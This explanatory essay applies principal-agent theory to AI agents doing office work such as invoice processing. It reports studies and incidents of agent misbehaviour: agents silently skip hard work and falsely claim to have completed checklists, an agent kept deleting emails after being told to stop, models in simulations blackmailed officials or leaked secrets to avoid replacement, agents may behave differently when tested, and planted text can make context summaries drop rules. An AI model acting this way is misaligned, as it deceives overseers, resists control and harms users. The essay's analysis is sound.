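Greenblatt tentatively blames graders that detect failed work more easily than missing work. Suppose a difficult part of a job has a 50% chance of success. The grader takes off 10 points for a visible failure or a missing part, but detects only one missing part in five. On average, an agent loses 5 points by attempting the part and 2 by silently leaving it out, so training favours leaving it out. This would explain why his agents skipped the parts they were most likely to get wrong. It might also explain why they were reluctant to test a finished program as a whole.

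Graders that check only the outcome can reward other unwanted conduct too. In *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), agents helped simulated patients obtain care from insurers, clinics and suppliers. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs, so a grader that checked only outcomes would have given all of them full marks. But in 254 of those runs the agents broke a rule, most often by acting without permission.

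But poor grading is a less obvious explanation for the 81 pages, because a program can easily count completed pages. If poor grading were the cause, the model would have had to learn to stop early on other kinds of work and carry the habit over.

A length penalty could explain that case more directly. Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, told Nolan that models became long-winded because the people who graded their answers used to prefer longer ones. Long answers are expensive, but developers can go too far in rewarding shorter ones. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio likewise told her that developers train models to avoid using too much computing power. Neither gave figures for the penalties in current models.

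Greenblatt also lists a length penalty and the risk of running out of context during training as possible causes. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context window was full. If attempts that ran out of context failed in training, finishing early would have scored better even without a length penalty. Either cause could be compatible with the long checking of software repairs, since tests can grade a repair automatically and extra checking may well have raised the score by more than the added length lowered it.

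The evidence for product settings is better, because one developer has said what it changed. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic traced that spring's complaints to three changes in its products. One of them, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how much a model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. Anthropic made this change because long waits had made the program seem frozen to some users.

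LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, reports that the other two changes were a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning during a session and a new instruction that limited its responses between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said it had also begun letting the model decide how much reasoning to use for a task (Fortune, 2026). Posting on Hacker News as bcherny, he described transcripts from a user who had set effort to high. The model had not reasoned at all in the steps where it invented details, while the steps with deep reasoning were correct. A user can fix this apparent carelessness by switching to a fixed amount of reasoning.

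Agents leave some work unfinished because they can't do it, or can't do it under particular conditions. When Liu and colleagues repeated 50 finance jobs with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, the success rate rose from 18% to 84%. The model could evidently do most of these jobs, but its earlier setup had kept it from finishing them. Codex gave it different tools and handled long records differently, and the experiment doesn't show which of these changes helped.

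Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each patient's case. One model's pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5%, and the other's from 44.0% to 97.2%. The models could carry out the steps but had often failed to find them, which points to inability rather than shirking. However, a known route also makes the job shorter, so it would also help a model that tended to stop early.

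The reported cases probably have different causes. Product settings explain at least some of the complaints about Claude Code in the spring, but they don't explain well why Greenblatt's agents skipped difficult parts more than easy ones. That pattern fits a mixture of poor grading and limited ability, and Greenblatt often couldn't tell which was responsible.

### Where the word "shirking" fits

Shirking depends on the delegate's cost of effort (c). An AI agent has no free time to protect, so it has no obvious equivalent of that cost while it works. A length penalty has the same mathematical role during training, and an agent trained with one may do less than the principal asked in cases where graders missed such omissions. That result can reasonably be called shirking, although the cost was the developer's and affected the agent's behavior before the job began.

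The economists' model may apply better to the agent's supplier. Computing power costs the supplier money, and if customers pay a flat subscription, the supplier keeps whatever it saves. Customers can't easily see how much reasoning went into each invoice, so this is hidden action with the supplier as the delegate. Anthropic said it lowered the default effort because of long waits, and it denies ever intentionally degrading its models, so the episode in the spring isn't evidence of shirking. Still, before rewriting the instructions, a manager whose agent suddenly seems lazy should check whether the supplier has changed a setting.

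Calling an agent a shirker can lead a manager to wrongly expect it to hide skipped work, as an employee would have good reason to do. Greenblatt found that when he asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. It was also much more responsive to a hint from him than to criticism from an AI reviewer, which it often answered with excuses. Asking directly takes little time and may reveal skipped work that the agent's report left out, but an agent that falsely states it has completed a checklist can't be relied on to answer truthfully every time.

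Greenblatt warns that his experience isn't typical. He gives agents very difficult tasks and lets them work alone for long periods, which makes these problems more common and easier to see. He doesn't believe the agents have a coherent hidden goal or are deliberately sabotaging the work. Opus 4.6 left far fewer jobs badly unfinished than Opus 4.5, which he attributes mostly to its larger context window. But he saw Opus 4.6 cheat much more, perhaps because he had started giving it harder tasks.

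In April 2026, he gave about a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for next year's agents as his were for the agents he used. He was more confident that agents would stop abandoning jobs for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work. He thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on work that is very hard to check, where even experts often disagree. If he is right, an invoice agent may soon open every delivery note, but the manager will still have to be wary of its advice on a disputed contract.

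## If AI agents do not tire, what limits their attention?

A tired clerk may miss a wrong total late in the afternoon that he would have caught in the morning. An AI agent does not tire. If a model receives the same text at midnight as at noon, and the supplier hasn't changed a setting in between, its output should be no worse. But an agent's work can still deteriorate over a long job, because the text the model receives changes with every step.

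### How people's attention fades

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a test in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps. Occasionally it took a double step, and they had to press a key. In a two-hour session, people missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter in each later half-hour.

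Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes, so better pay would probably not have helped observers find many more submarines. Breaks help. In an experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, people responded more and more slowly over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, but improved after an interruption. Some of the decrement may come from hesitancy rather than a loss of attention. *Beyond detection rate* points out that detection rates also depend on how willing people are to report a signal, and an observer who becomes less willing will press the key less often even if he sees just as well.

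Lack of sleep has larger effects. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment*, tested the hand-eye coordination of the same people when they were sleepy and when they had been drinking. After 17 hours awake, they did about as badly as with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, the legal driving limit in many countries, and after 24 hours about as badly as at 0.10%.

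People get better at a task as they repeat it over weeks and months. In *A Theory of the Acquisition of Speed-Skill* (1959), Crossman found that cigar makers kept getting faster for about two years. An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so processing 999 invoices can help it with the next one only if something about them is still in its context window or in a file it reads.

### Why a large context window is not enough

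Developers measure the context window in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some current models have windows of a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. A long job can fill even a window this large, because the record includes every contract the agent opened and every error message it received.

Text can also have little effect even while it is in the window. To produce each new token, the model repeatedly calculates how much weight to give each earlier one. The weights in each calculation add up to 1, so a ten-word instruction competes with more text as the record grows. Its position also matters. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of a long text, and did worse when it was in the middle. Larger models have since become much better at using long texts, but a bigger window doesn't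 help with an instruction that is no longer in it.

### Instructions lost in compaction

When the record approaches the limit of the window, or a lower threshold set by the developer, the program has a model summarise it. The summary replaces the older text, a process called compaction, and the agent carries on from there. A summary might state that the agent has matched 412 of 600 invoices and found nine disputes, which is enough to continue the job. But it might leave out an instruction from the start of the session not to pay a certain supplier until the lawyers have called, because nothing in the last two hundred steps concerned that supplier.

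*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured this loss on long programming tasks. About one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction, and about two were missing after the tenth. The goal and the agent's progress survived because the agent could re-read its files, but the rules existed only in the context. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone far more often than descriptions of what to build.

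When the researchers forced models with million-token windows to compact their records at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, the models' task scores barely changed. A company that chose an agent by its benchmark score could therefore miss that the agent loses rules.

When an agent loses a rule, it often breaks it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models in 1,323 episodes. The models never broke a rule while it was visible, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of episodes. All of these violations occurred when the summary had dropped the rule, and the models broke the rule in 38% of those cases. If both percentages cover the same episodes, the summaries dropped the rule about four times out of five.

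The damage was 8.3 times greater for an organisation's own policies than for firm safety norms. A model has probably been trained not to leak passwords, but a company's rule that any purchase over $2,000 needs two quotes appears only in the model's instructions. Chen also showed that an attacker can plant text that makes the summary omit a rule. One model resisted a standard version of this attack, but broke the rule in 65% of episodes after Chen optimised the text. At the invoice desk, such text could arrive in a supplier's PDF.

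In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, which Willison reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails and kept going after she told it several times to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that she had to run to the computer to stop it.

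Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. Yue herself blamed compaction, but experiments show that her explanation is plausible. In an inbox test reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), compaction led to the same kind of failure.

Yue tested the agent for weeks before she trusted it, much as an employer watches a new clerk during probation. But the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the agent's good record there didn't show whether it would keep to its instructions afterward. A manager who wants to know that has to test the agent on a job long enough for compaction to happen, preferably several times.

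### Errors that lead to more errors

Even if every instruction stays in the context window, the agent's own mistakes stay there too. As we saw earlier, one misread order number can spoil every later lookup. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that earlier errors can also make a model more likely to make new ones, even when the new step is no harder than the earlier ones.

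In one study, models received a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most models did the first step almost perfectly. But when models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, even the best model tested this way had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

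Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers:

1. They gave a model a history in which all its previous answers were correct. If it still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, the length of the text was the cause.
2. They gave it histories in which a chosen share of those answers was wrong. Any further fall at turn 100 came from the errors.

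Both the length of the history and the errors in it made the models less accurate. The largest models largely overcame the effect of length, and were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct. But they still did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. They note that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it.

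Earlier errors may not lower the accuracy of models that reason before answering. The reasoning models in the experiment, all from the Qwen3 family, kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and they didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning. Many current agents also reason before they act, so the effect is probably weaker in them than in the models that answered directly. But Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in more realistic agent tests, and the experiment's task, adding up numbers, leaves out most of what can go wrong in office work.

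An agent can also drift from its goal gradually, without losing the instruction or making an obvious mistake. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents one goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context. For example, an agent told to hold disputed invoices might pay one after a supplier complains, then do the same for later complaints. The models tested are now old, so 100,000 tokens shouldn't be taken as a limit for current ones.

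### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small risks add up when every step has to succeed. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a seemingly small improvement in a model can make much longer jobs possible.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. He assumed that the agent runs the same risk of failure in each hour that a skilled person would need for the job. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If T is the length of job it completes half the time, its chance of completing a job of length t is

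S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the length of job it completes 80% of the time:

t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32T

Doubling the length of a job squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

This fitted METR's early data reasonably well, but the gap between the two lengths has since become larger.

| | Completed half the time | Completed 80% of the time | Ratio |
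|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | T | 0.32T | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 0.09 |

According to METR figures reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 completes jobs of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time and jobs of 27 minutes 80% of the time. If its risk of failure stayed constant throughout a job, it should complete jobs of 93 minutes 80% of the time.

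### Jobs of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty

One explanation is that METR's tasks are a mixture of hard and easy ones. Suppose 40% are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. Within each group, the risk of failure per hour is constant.

| Length of job | Success on hard kind | Success on easy kind | Success overall |
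|---|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 52% | 98% | 80% |
| 4 hours 46 minutes | 0.1% | 83% | 50% |

These invented numbers nearly match the result for Opus 4.5. The agent fails many short jobs because they are the hard kind, but it completes most long jobs of the easy kind. A manager who saw only the overall figures might think the agent becomes more reliable after the first half-hour, although its risk of failure per hour stays constant within each job.

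METR's data show this sort of mixture. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also found that tasks of the same length varied greatly in how hard they were for models. The kind of job may therefore matter more to the manager than its length.

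Varied difficulty is only one possible explanation. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows the risk of failure to change during a task and concluded that the risk falls for every model. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). In Hamilton's analysis, the risk falls even faster for people. Ord had already noticed that people in METR's tests succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour jobs and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour jobs, where a constant risk would give 6%. Perhaps people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, but a group of people with different abilities would also produce such a curve.

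Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that a curve of success against task length isn't enough to determine how risk changes within a task. When the ratio is a quarter or less, as it is for Opus 4.5, METR's usual type of curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to complete the same one-hour job twice as it is to complete one two-hour job of the same kind. It is more likely to complete the two-hour job if the risk falls as a job goes on, and less likely if the risk rises.

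Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling risk in any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, the risk seemed to rise. In the newer data, that rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people rather than estimated how long they would take. The test rests on assumptions that these data can't confirm, and the paper is a preprint by one author who relied heavily on AI tools for the mathematics. The results give good reason to doubt that agents become more reliable as a job goes on, but they are weak evidence that agents become less reliable.

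The 80% figures are uncertain. METR (2026) found that occasional failures on very easy tasks distort the curve. When its analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 80% figure almost doubled to over 2 hours, and its 50% figure fell from 12 hours to 9. In a comment on Moss's analysis, a METR researcher gave a newer 80% figure of 42 minutes, apparently for Opus 4.5. Moss's estimate for a randomly chosen task was about 5 minutes. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the newest models have no dependable ratio.

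Invoices need to be right far more than 80% of the time, and at such high success rates the two curves give very different predictions. If the risk of failure is constant, a model that completes 12-hour jobs half the time should succeed 99% of the time on jobs of about 10 minutes. On Hamilton's curve, with the value typical of AI agents, it would reach 99% only on jobs of about 40 seconds. METR (2026) estimates that measuring such high success rates properly would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, so it is easier for a company to count the errors on its own invoices.

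### Breaks, shifts and handover notes

A break doesn't help an AI agent, because its context window holds the same text an hour later. The nearest equivalent is a fresh session, which starts without the old errors and clutter. In the experiment with the running total, removing earlier turns from the context reduced self-conditioning, but asking the model to check its own answers didn't fully solve the problem. A manager who finds several mistakes in an agent's work should consider starting a new session with the correct figures instead of pointing out each mistake in the old one.

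Shift limits still make sense for agents if the manager sets them in tokens or compactions instead of hours. An agent that hands over before its first compaction has worked from the original wording of its instructions throughout. It should hand over well before its context window is full, since some agents have ended jobs prematurely as they approached the limit.

Dividing a job into shifts does not by itself make an agent more likely to finish it, however. An agent with a half-life of 8 hours has a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour job. If the manager splits the job into four 2-hour parts, each has an 84% chance of success, but the chance that all four succeed is still 50%. If someone checks each part, catches every failure and has the agent try that part once more, the chance of completing all four rises to 90%, assuming the second attempt is independent of the first. Trying again won't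 help when the agent always fails at a certain kind of work, as GPT-5 did on a third of METR's medium-length tasks.

Managers repeat important instructions to employees because people forget, and the same precaution works well for agents if the program does it automatically. Chen had the program keep the rule outside the summary and put it back word for word after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%, though Chen also reports cases where the method fails. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a tool that finds such rules in the conversation, which would help when a user mentions one in passing. Just saving the old record to a file seems less useful. In the tests on programming tasks, this didn't consistently beat an ordinary summary, perhaps because an agent that has lost a rule has no reason to look for it.

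A handover note between sessions is also a summary, so it can lose the same things. A clerk who takes over a desk can ask her predecessor why one supplier's invoices are in a separate pile. An agent starting a new session has only the note and the files it can open, which may not show that anything needs explaining. The note should therefore copy standing instructions exactly and list the work that nobody has checked. The note can also repeat a false report, so the program should take the count of matched invoices from the transcript instead.

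Checklists protect people against lapses of memory, and they can help agents in the same way, since a list in a file survives compaction. But the agent shouldn't be the only one to tick the boxes, because, as Greenblatt found, an agent may say it has gone through a checklist when it hasn't.

Rotation helps less with AI agents than with human employees. Moving a clerk to another desk relieves monotony and brings in someone with different habits. Replacing one copy of an agent with another provides a clean context window but keeps the same weights, and therefore many of the same blind spots, so switching to a different model would change more.

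Unlike a clerk, an agent also doesn't need to work through a pile of invoices in one sitting. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task, because they can be divided among many sessions. A company could give every invoice its own session, with the full instructions at the top and no earlier mistakes in the context window. But no session would include the whole pile. A clerk might notice that a supplier has sent the same invoice twice under different numbers, or has started adding a freight charge to every bill. An agent that sees one invoice at a time could notice either only if it had been told to search the ledger for similar invoices.

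## Do pay, penalties and reputation work on an AI agent?

Fresh sessions and repeated instructions improve the conditions in which an AI agent works. Employers also try to influence what human employees want, by rewarding good work and punishing bad work, and they try to hire people who will do well. Rewards, punishments and selective hiring each depend on an assumption that may not hold for a model.

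| Method | How it works on an employee | What would have to be true of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance pay | Extra money makes careful work worth the effort | A promised reward improves its work |
| Warnings and dismissal | She works well to keep her income and position | The prospect of replacement makes it more careful and has no worse effects |
| Liability | She may have to repay losses she causes | It has something to lose, and this affects what it does |
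| References | Her past conduct predicts her future conduct | The version on offer is the one that earned the record |
| Probation | The employer sees her ordinary work before relying on her | It works the same way during the trial and afterwards |

### How large does a bonus have to be?

Rauba and colleagues illustrate performance pay with a gold mine. The owner can see whether a miner finds $2,000 or $500 worth of gold, but not whether the miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds.

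1. On a fixed wage, hard work earns the miner nothing extra, so he shirks. The example assumes he has no other job to go to, so the owner pays the lowest possible wage, zero, and expects 1/3 × $2,000 + 2/3 × $500 = $1,000.
2. If the owner offers a bonus *b* for the larger find, hard work raises the miner's expected pay by *b*/3. He works hard if this is at least as much as the effort costs him, so *b* must be at least three times that cost.
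3. A bonus of $100 is enough if the miner would pay up to $33 to avoid the effort. The owner then expects 2/3 × $1,900 + 1/3 × $500, or about $1,433.

The calculation works because the miner wants the money. An AI agent has no use for a bonus, so raising *b* shouldn't motivate it. Offering a bonus in the prompt might still improve its work, because models learn from text in which people try harder when someone pays them.

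### Promised tips and threats

A social media post claimed that language models give better answers when offered a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested this on the models of the time, with tips from $1 to $1,000. For newer models, the best evidence on promised pay comes from *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), which gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure people's effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Each model did each task 20 times with each version of the prompt.

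The models got 68.6% of answers right when promised $0.50 per correct answer, 68.1% when told there would be no pay, and 68.5% with a neutral prompt. None of the differences was statistically significant. For most combinations of model and task, the difference was no more than two answers out of 20, and the same model often did better with pay on one task and worse on another.

Many models can vary how long they reason before answering, so Belotti and colleagues go too far in concluding that a model always exerts the maximum effort its design allows. Their experiment also left little room for extra effort to show up in the results. They capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, and the models already got at least 90% right on four of the eight tasks.

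In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough for the researchers to rank the outcomes for each model and predict 94.4% of further choices. They then entered the models in a writing competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. Three other language models compared the texts without seeing the promise.

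| Added to the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks highly | A prize it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do the job well | The same prompt without the appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize | No prize | 40.5% |

Chance would give 50%, so a prize the models preferred made no detectable difference. Yet the models could do better, because a simple appeal to do so improved the text in most cases. Some of that improvement may reflect the judges' tendency to prefer longer texts, since the appeal made incident reports 66 words longer on average. In translation, where a writer has less freedom to add material, texts written after the appeal won only 61.8% of comparisons.

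The harmful prizes made the work worse even though the researchers had removed open refusals. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), which tested five older models, including GPT-4o, also found it easier to worsen a model's work than to improve it. Telling a model that its task was meaningless reliably lowered the quality of its work. Promising $1,000 or threatening punishment made models report more motivation and choose the task more often, but had mixed effects on quality. A manager who asked an agent how motivated it was might therefore believe that a useless bonus had worked. Emotional appeals are no more dependable. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional phrases usually changed accuracy only slightly, and in different directions for different tasks and models.

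People don't always respond to a bonus either. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy raised human raters' score from 67.3% to 68.9%, which was not statistically significant. On the items that an AI model had got wrong, which were also harder for people, the bonus raised their score from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was only just significant. A bonus can't give people a skill they lack, and it adds little if they are already trying. However, the raters could expect to be paid, whereas the models were only given a sentence about money.

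Models can reason about incentives without responding to them in their own work. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game by Kirshner and colleagues in which models played both employer and worker. Those playing the employer preferred enforceable incentive contracts to contracts based on trust, and more deliberation brought the models' choices closer to economic theory. The task in such a game is to choose well for a self-interested character, so it doesn't follow that the same model would check an invoice more carefully if offered a tip.

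Threats of replacement have had a stronger effect in some experiments, but a harmful one. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations by Anthropic in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The simulations left the models few other options, so they don't show that an ordinary invoice agent would try to avoid replacement. But they are a good reason to leave threats of replacement out of its instructions. The company can still replace an agent that does bad work, but this prevents further errors only if the new agent runs on a different model or has better instructions.

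### Who does respond to money?

Training takes the place of incentives in an AI agent, and the developer controls it. A manager can choose a supplier and write instructions, but can't change what the training rewarded. Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, warn against treating training scores as pay or punishment (*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2026). The scores change the model, but it doesn't fear a low score the way an employee fears losing money.

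The people who run the model do want money, and their choices affect the quality of the work. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a contractor who secretly chooses the model and how much computing effort it uses. The customer pays the contractor a share of the result's value.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs the invoice agent for a company, and each correctly processed invoice is worth $20 to the company. A cheap model costs 2 cents per invoice and gets 90% right, while a better one costs 9 cents and gets 97% right. If the company pays a fixed fee, the firm saves 7 cents per invoice by using the cheap model. If the company instead pays a share *s* of the value, the better model brings in an extra *s* × $20 × 0.07, or $1.40 × *s*, per invoice on average. The better model is then more profitable for the firm if *s* is above 5%.

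Sreenivas and Larson also find a threshold at which the contractor switches models. They tested the theory in simulations based on real models' results in mathematics and general knowledge. When both sides learned by trial and error, their contracts and choices ended up close to those the theory predicts. A real contract would need a way to count correct invoices without letting the contractor game the count. A small company on a standard subscription usually can't negotiate such terms, but it can switch to another provider.

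A company's choice of AI supplier affects whose interests its agent may serve. A clerk might favour a stationery company in return for a bribe. An AI agent can't profit from a bribe, but its supplier can profit from the agent's recommendations. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a test of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Before letting an agent buy anything, the company should test whether the agent favours its supplier's commercial partners.

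### Hiring tests and new versions

A company can test an AI agent far more thoroughly than a job applicant. If a delegate gets each invoice wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* correct invoices in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 600 correct invoices in a row, a manager can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.5%, and after 3,000, below about 0.1%.

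A clerk might need months of probation to process 3,000 invoices, but several copies of an agent can quickly process that many, using invoices that staff have already checked. The result also applies to every copy with the same model, instructions and tools, whereas an employer learns nothing about the next clerk from one clerk's probation. The invoices need to be varied, because if all 3,000 come from ten suppliers who use the same forms, the employer learns little about how the agent will handle an eleventh. The trial sessions also have to be as long as the real ones, as Summer Yue's small test inbox showed.

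A trial should also measure cost. Cheong and colleagues cite a finding that a model can use up to thirty times as many tokens in one run as in another on the same coding task, and that models underestimate how many they will use. An agent's own cost estimate is therefore a poor basis for a budget.

Public benchmark scores are a weak substitute for a reference or a professional qualification. Professions have licensing exams, disciplinary rules and court decisions that establish what a competent practitioner does. As Cheong and colleagues point out, benchmarks rank models but don't set a minimum standard of conduct. An employer can't tell from a high mathematics score whether an agent will hold back a disputed payment.

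Even the company's own test results can become outdated as soon as the agent switches to a new model version. In the experiment on promised pay, average accuracy rose by 22 percentage points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5. A better average can also hide new errors. Suppose the old version got 40 of 2,000 test invoices wrong and the new one gets only 20 wrong, but the old version handled 15 of those 20 correctly. A clerk who knows where to look for the old version's errors may then miss most of the new version's errors.

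Employees change too, for instance when they fall ill or lose interest, but they rarely all change at once. A company should therefore repeat the trial whenever the supplier changes the model or its settings. If the supplier lets customers choose a fixed version, the company can keep using the old one until the new one has passed. The record of a model's earlier versions is some evidence about the developer, but it can't replace a new trial.

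### What if the agent recognises the test?

An employee on probation may behave better than she will once her job is permanent. Rauba and colleagues see the same problem in AI agents that try to infer whether they are in a test or in real use, and adjust their behaviour to match. Such an agent could look trustworthy until it gets more freedom.

A larger test doesn't solve this problem. If an agent makes errors on 0.1% of invoices when it recognises a test and on 2% in real use, testing it on 30,000 invoices instead of 3,000 will only give a more precise estimate of the 0.1%. This difference in error rates could arise without any plan to deceive, for example if training rewarded extra care in situations that looked like tests. Models can also react to mistaken beliefs about a test, as they did in the ExploitGym incident.

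It helps to make the trial resemble the job, because an invented supplier name or a missing bank account might reveal to the agent that it is being tested. The company can run the agent on today's invoices beside the clerk who normally handles them, give it the usual tools, and block only the final payment. The manager should also keep comparing results after the agent starts real work, because a gap between the trial and daily use is the clearest sign that the agent behaves differently when tested. The studies on pay and motivation don't show how often this happens in office work.

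### How an agent learns from a mistake

If a clerk pays the same freight charge twice, her manager can explain the error once and expect her to remember it. She may also apply the lesson to other charges and warn a colleague. An AI agent won't remember the correction in a new session unless its input includes it.

| Where the correction goes | Which copies receive it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
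| The current session | Only the one in that session | The correction disappears when the session ends, or earlier in compaction |
| A memory file | Every copy that opens the file | A copy doesn't read it, or an agent has recorded the lesson wrongly |
| The standing instructions | Every copy that starts with the new instructions | A badly worded rule causes errors everywhere |
| The model's weights | Every copy of the retrained version | Other behaviour changes too, and often only the developer can retrain the model |

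A manager should not rely on an agent's promise to remember something. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a memory file, but they were still in the current session. The manager should check the file's contents, then start a new session and test whether the agent repeats the old mistake.

Changing the standing instructions can correct the error at ten branches by the next morning, which would take much longer with ten clerks. But the speed makes a bad correction more dangerous. If the manager writes "Reject repeated freight charges", every branch may begin to reject legitimate charges for separate deliveries. With ten clerks, one might ask what the manager meant, and the others might each interpret the rule differently. So the company should rerun some of its old test invoices after each change,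 including some unrelated to freight.

### How much of the theory still applies?

Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should treat systems of several AI agents as principal-agent problems, because each agent has information that the principal can't easily observe and may have different goals from the principal. On this view, an agent that hides current misconduct is a case of moral hazard, and one that behaves well to gain trust it can use later is a case of adverse selection. Economists already have remedies for both, such as screening, reputation systems and tournaments.

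One objection to these remedies is that they assume delegates rationally pursue their own gain, which even people often don't do. Rauba and colleagues reply that the assumption may suit AI agents better than people, because developers train agents to optimise an objective. But the training algorithm does the optimising, and the agent it produces won't necessarily value a reward that a principal later offers. The experiments with promised prizes suggest that it often doesn't. Screening can still work, since a test reveals differences between agents whether or not they want to pass, but a tournament needs contestants who try harder because they want to win.

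*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* is more sceptical. It concludes that small changes in the assumptions of economic models can reverse their results, so a finding about salesmen or executives may not apply to AI. The models also offer little insight into harms the principal does not foresee. The economist Daniel Garrett told its authors that it is easy to write a model in which a principal rewards an outcome without realising that the delegate can reach it in a harmful way. The harm follows so directly from the assumption that economists have had little reason to study it. But someone delegating to an AI agent may mainly need to find out whether such a harmful method exists.

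The essay treats the lack of wages as a smaller problem. It suggests that economic models could replace pay with something else an AI cares about, such as computing power. This would help only if the AI did better work to get it, and an AI's stated preferences are poor evidence that it would. The essay also mentions a branch of theory that leaves out wages and studies how a principal should restrict the delegate's choices. That approach depends on whether the restrictions hold, so it may suit AI agents better than theories of pay.

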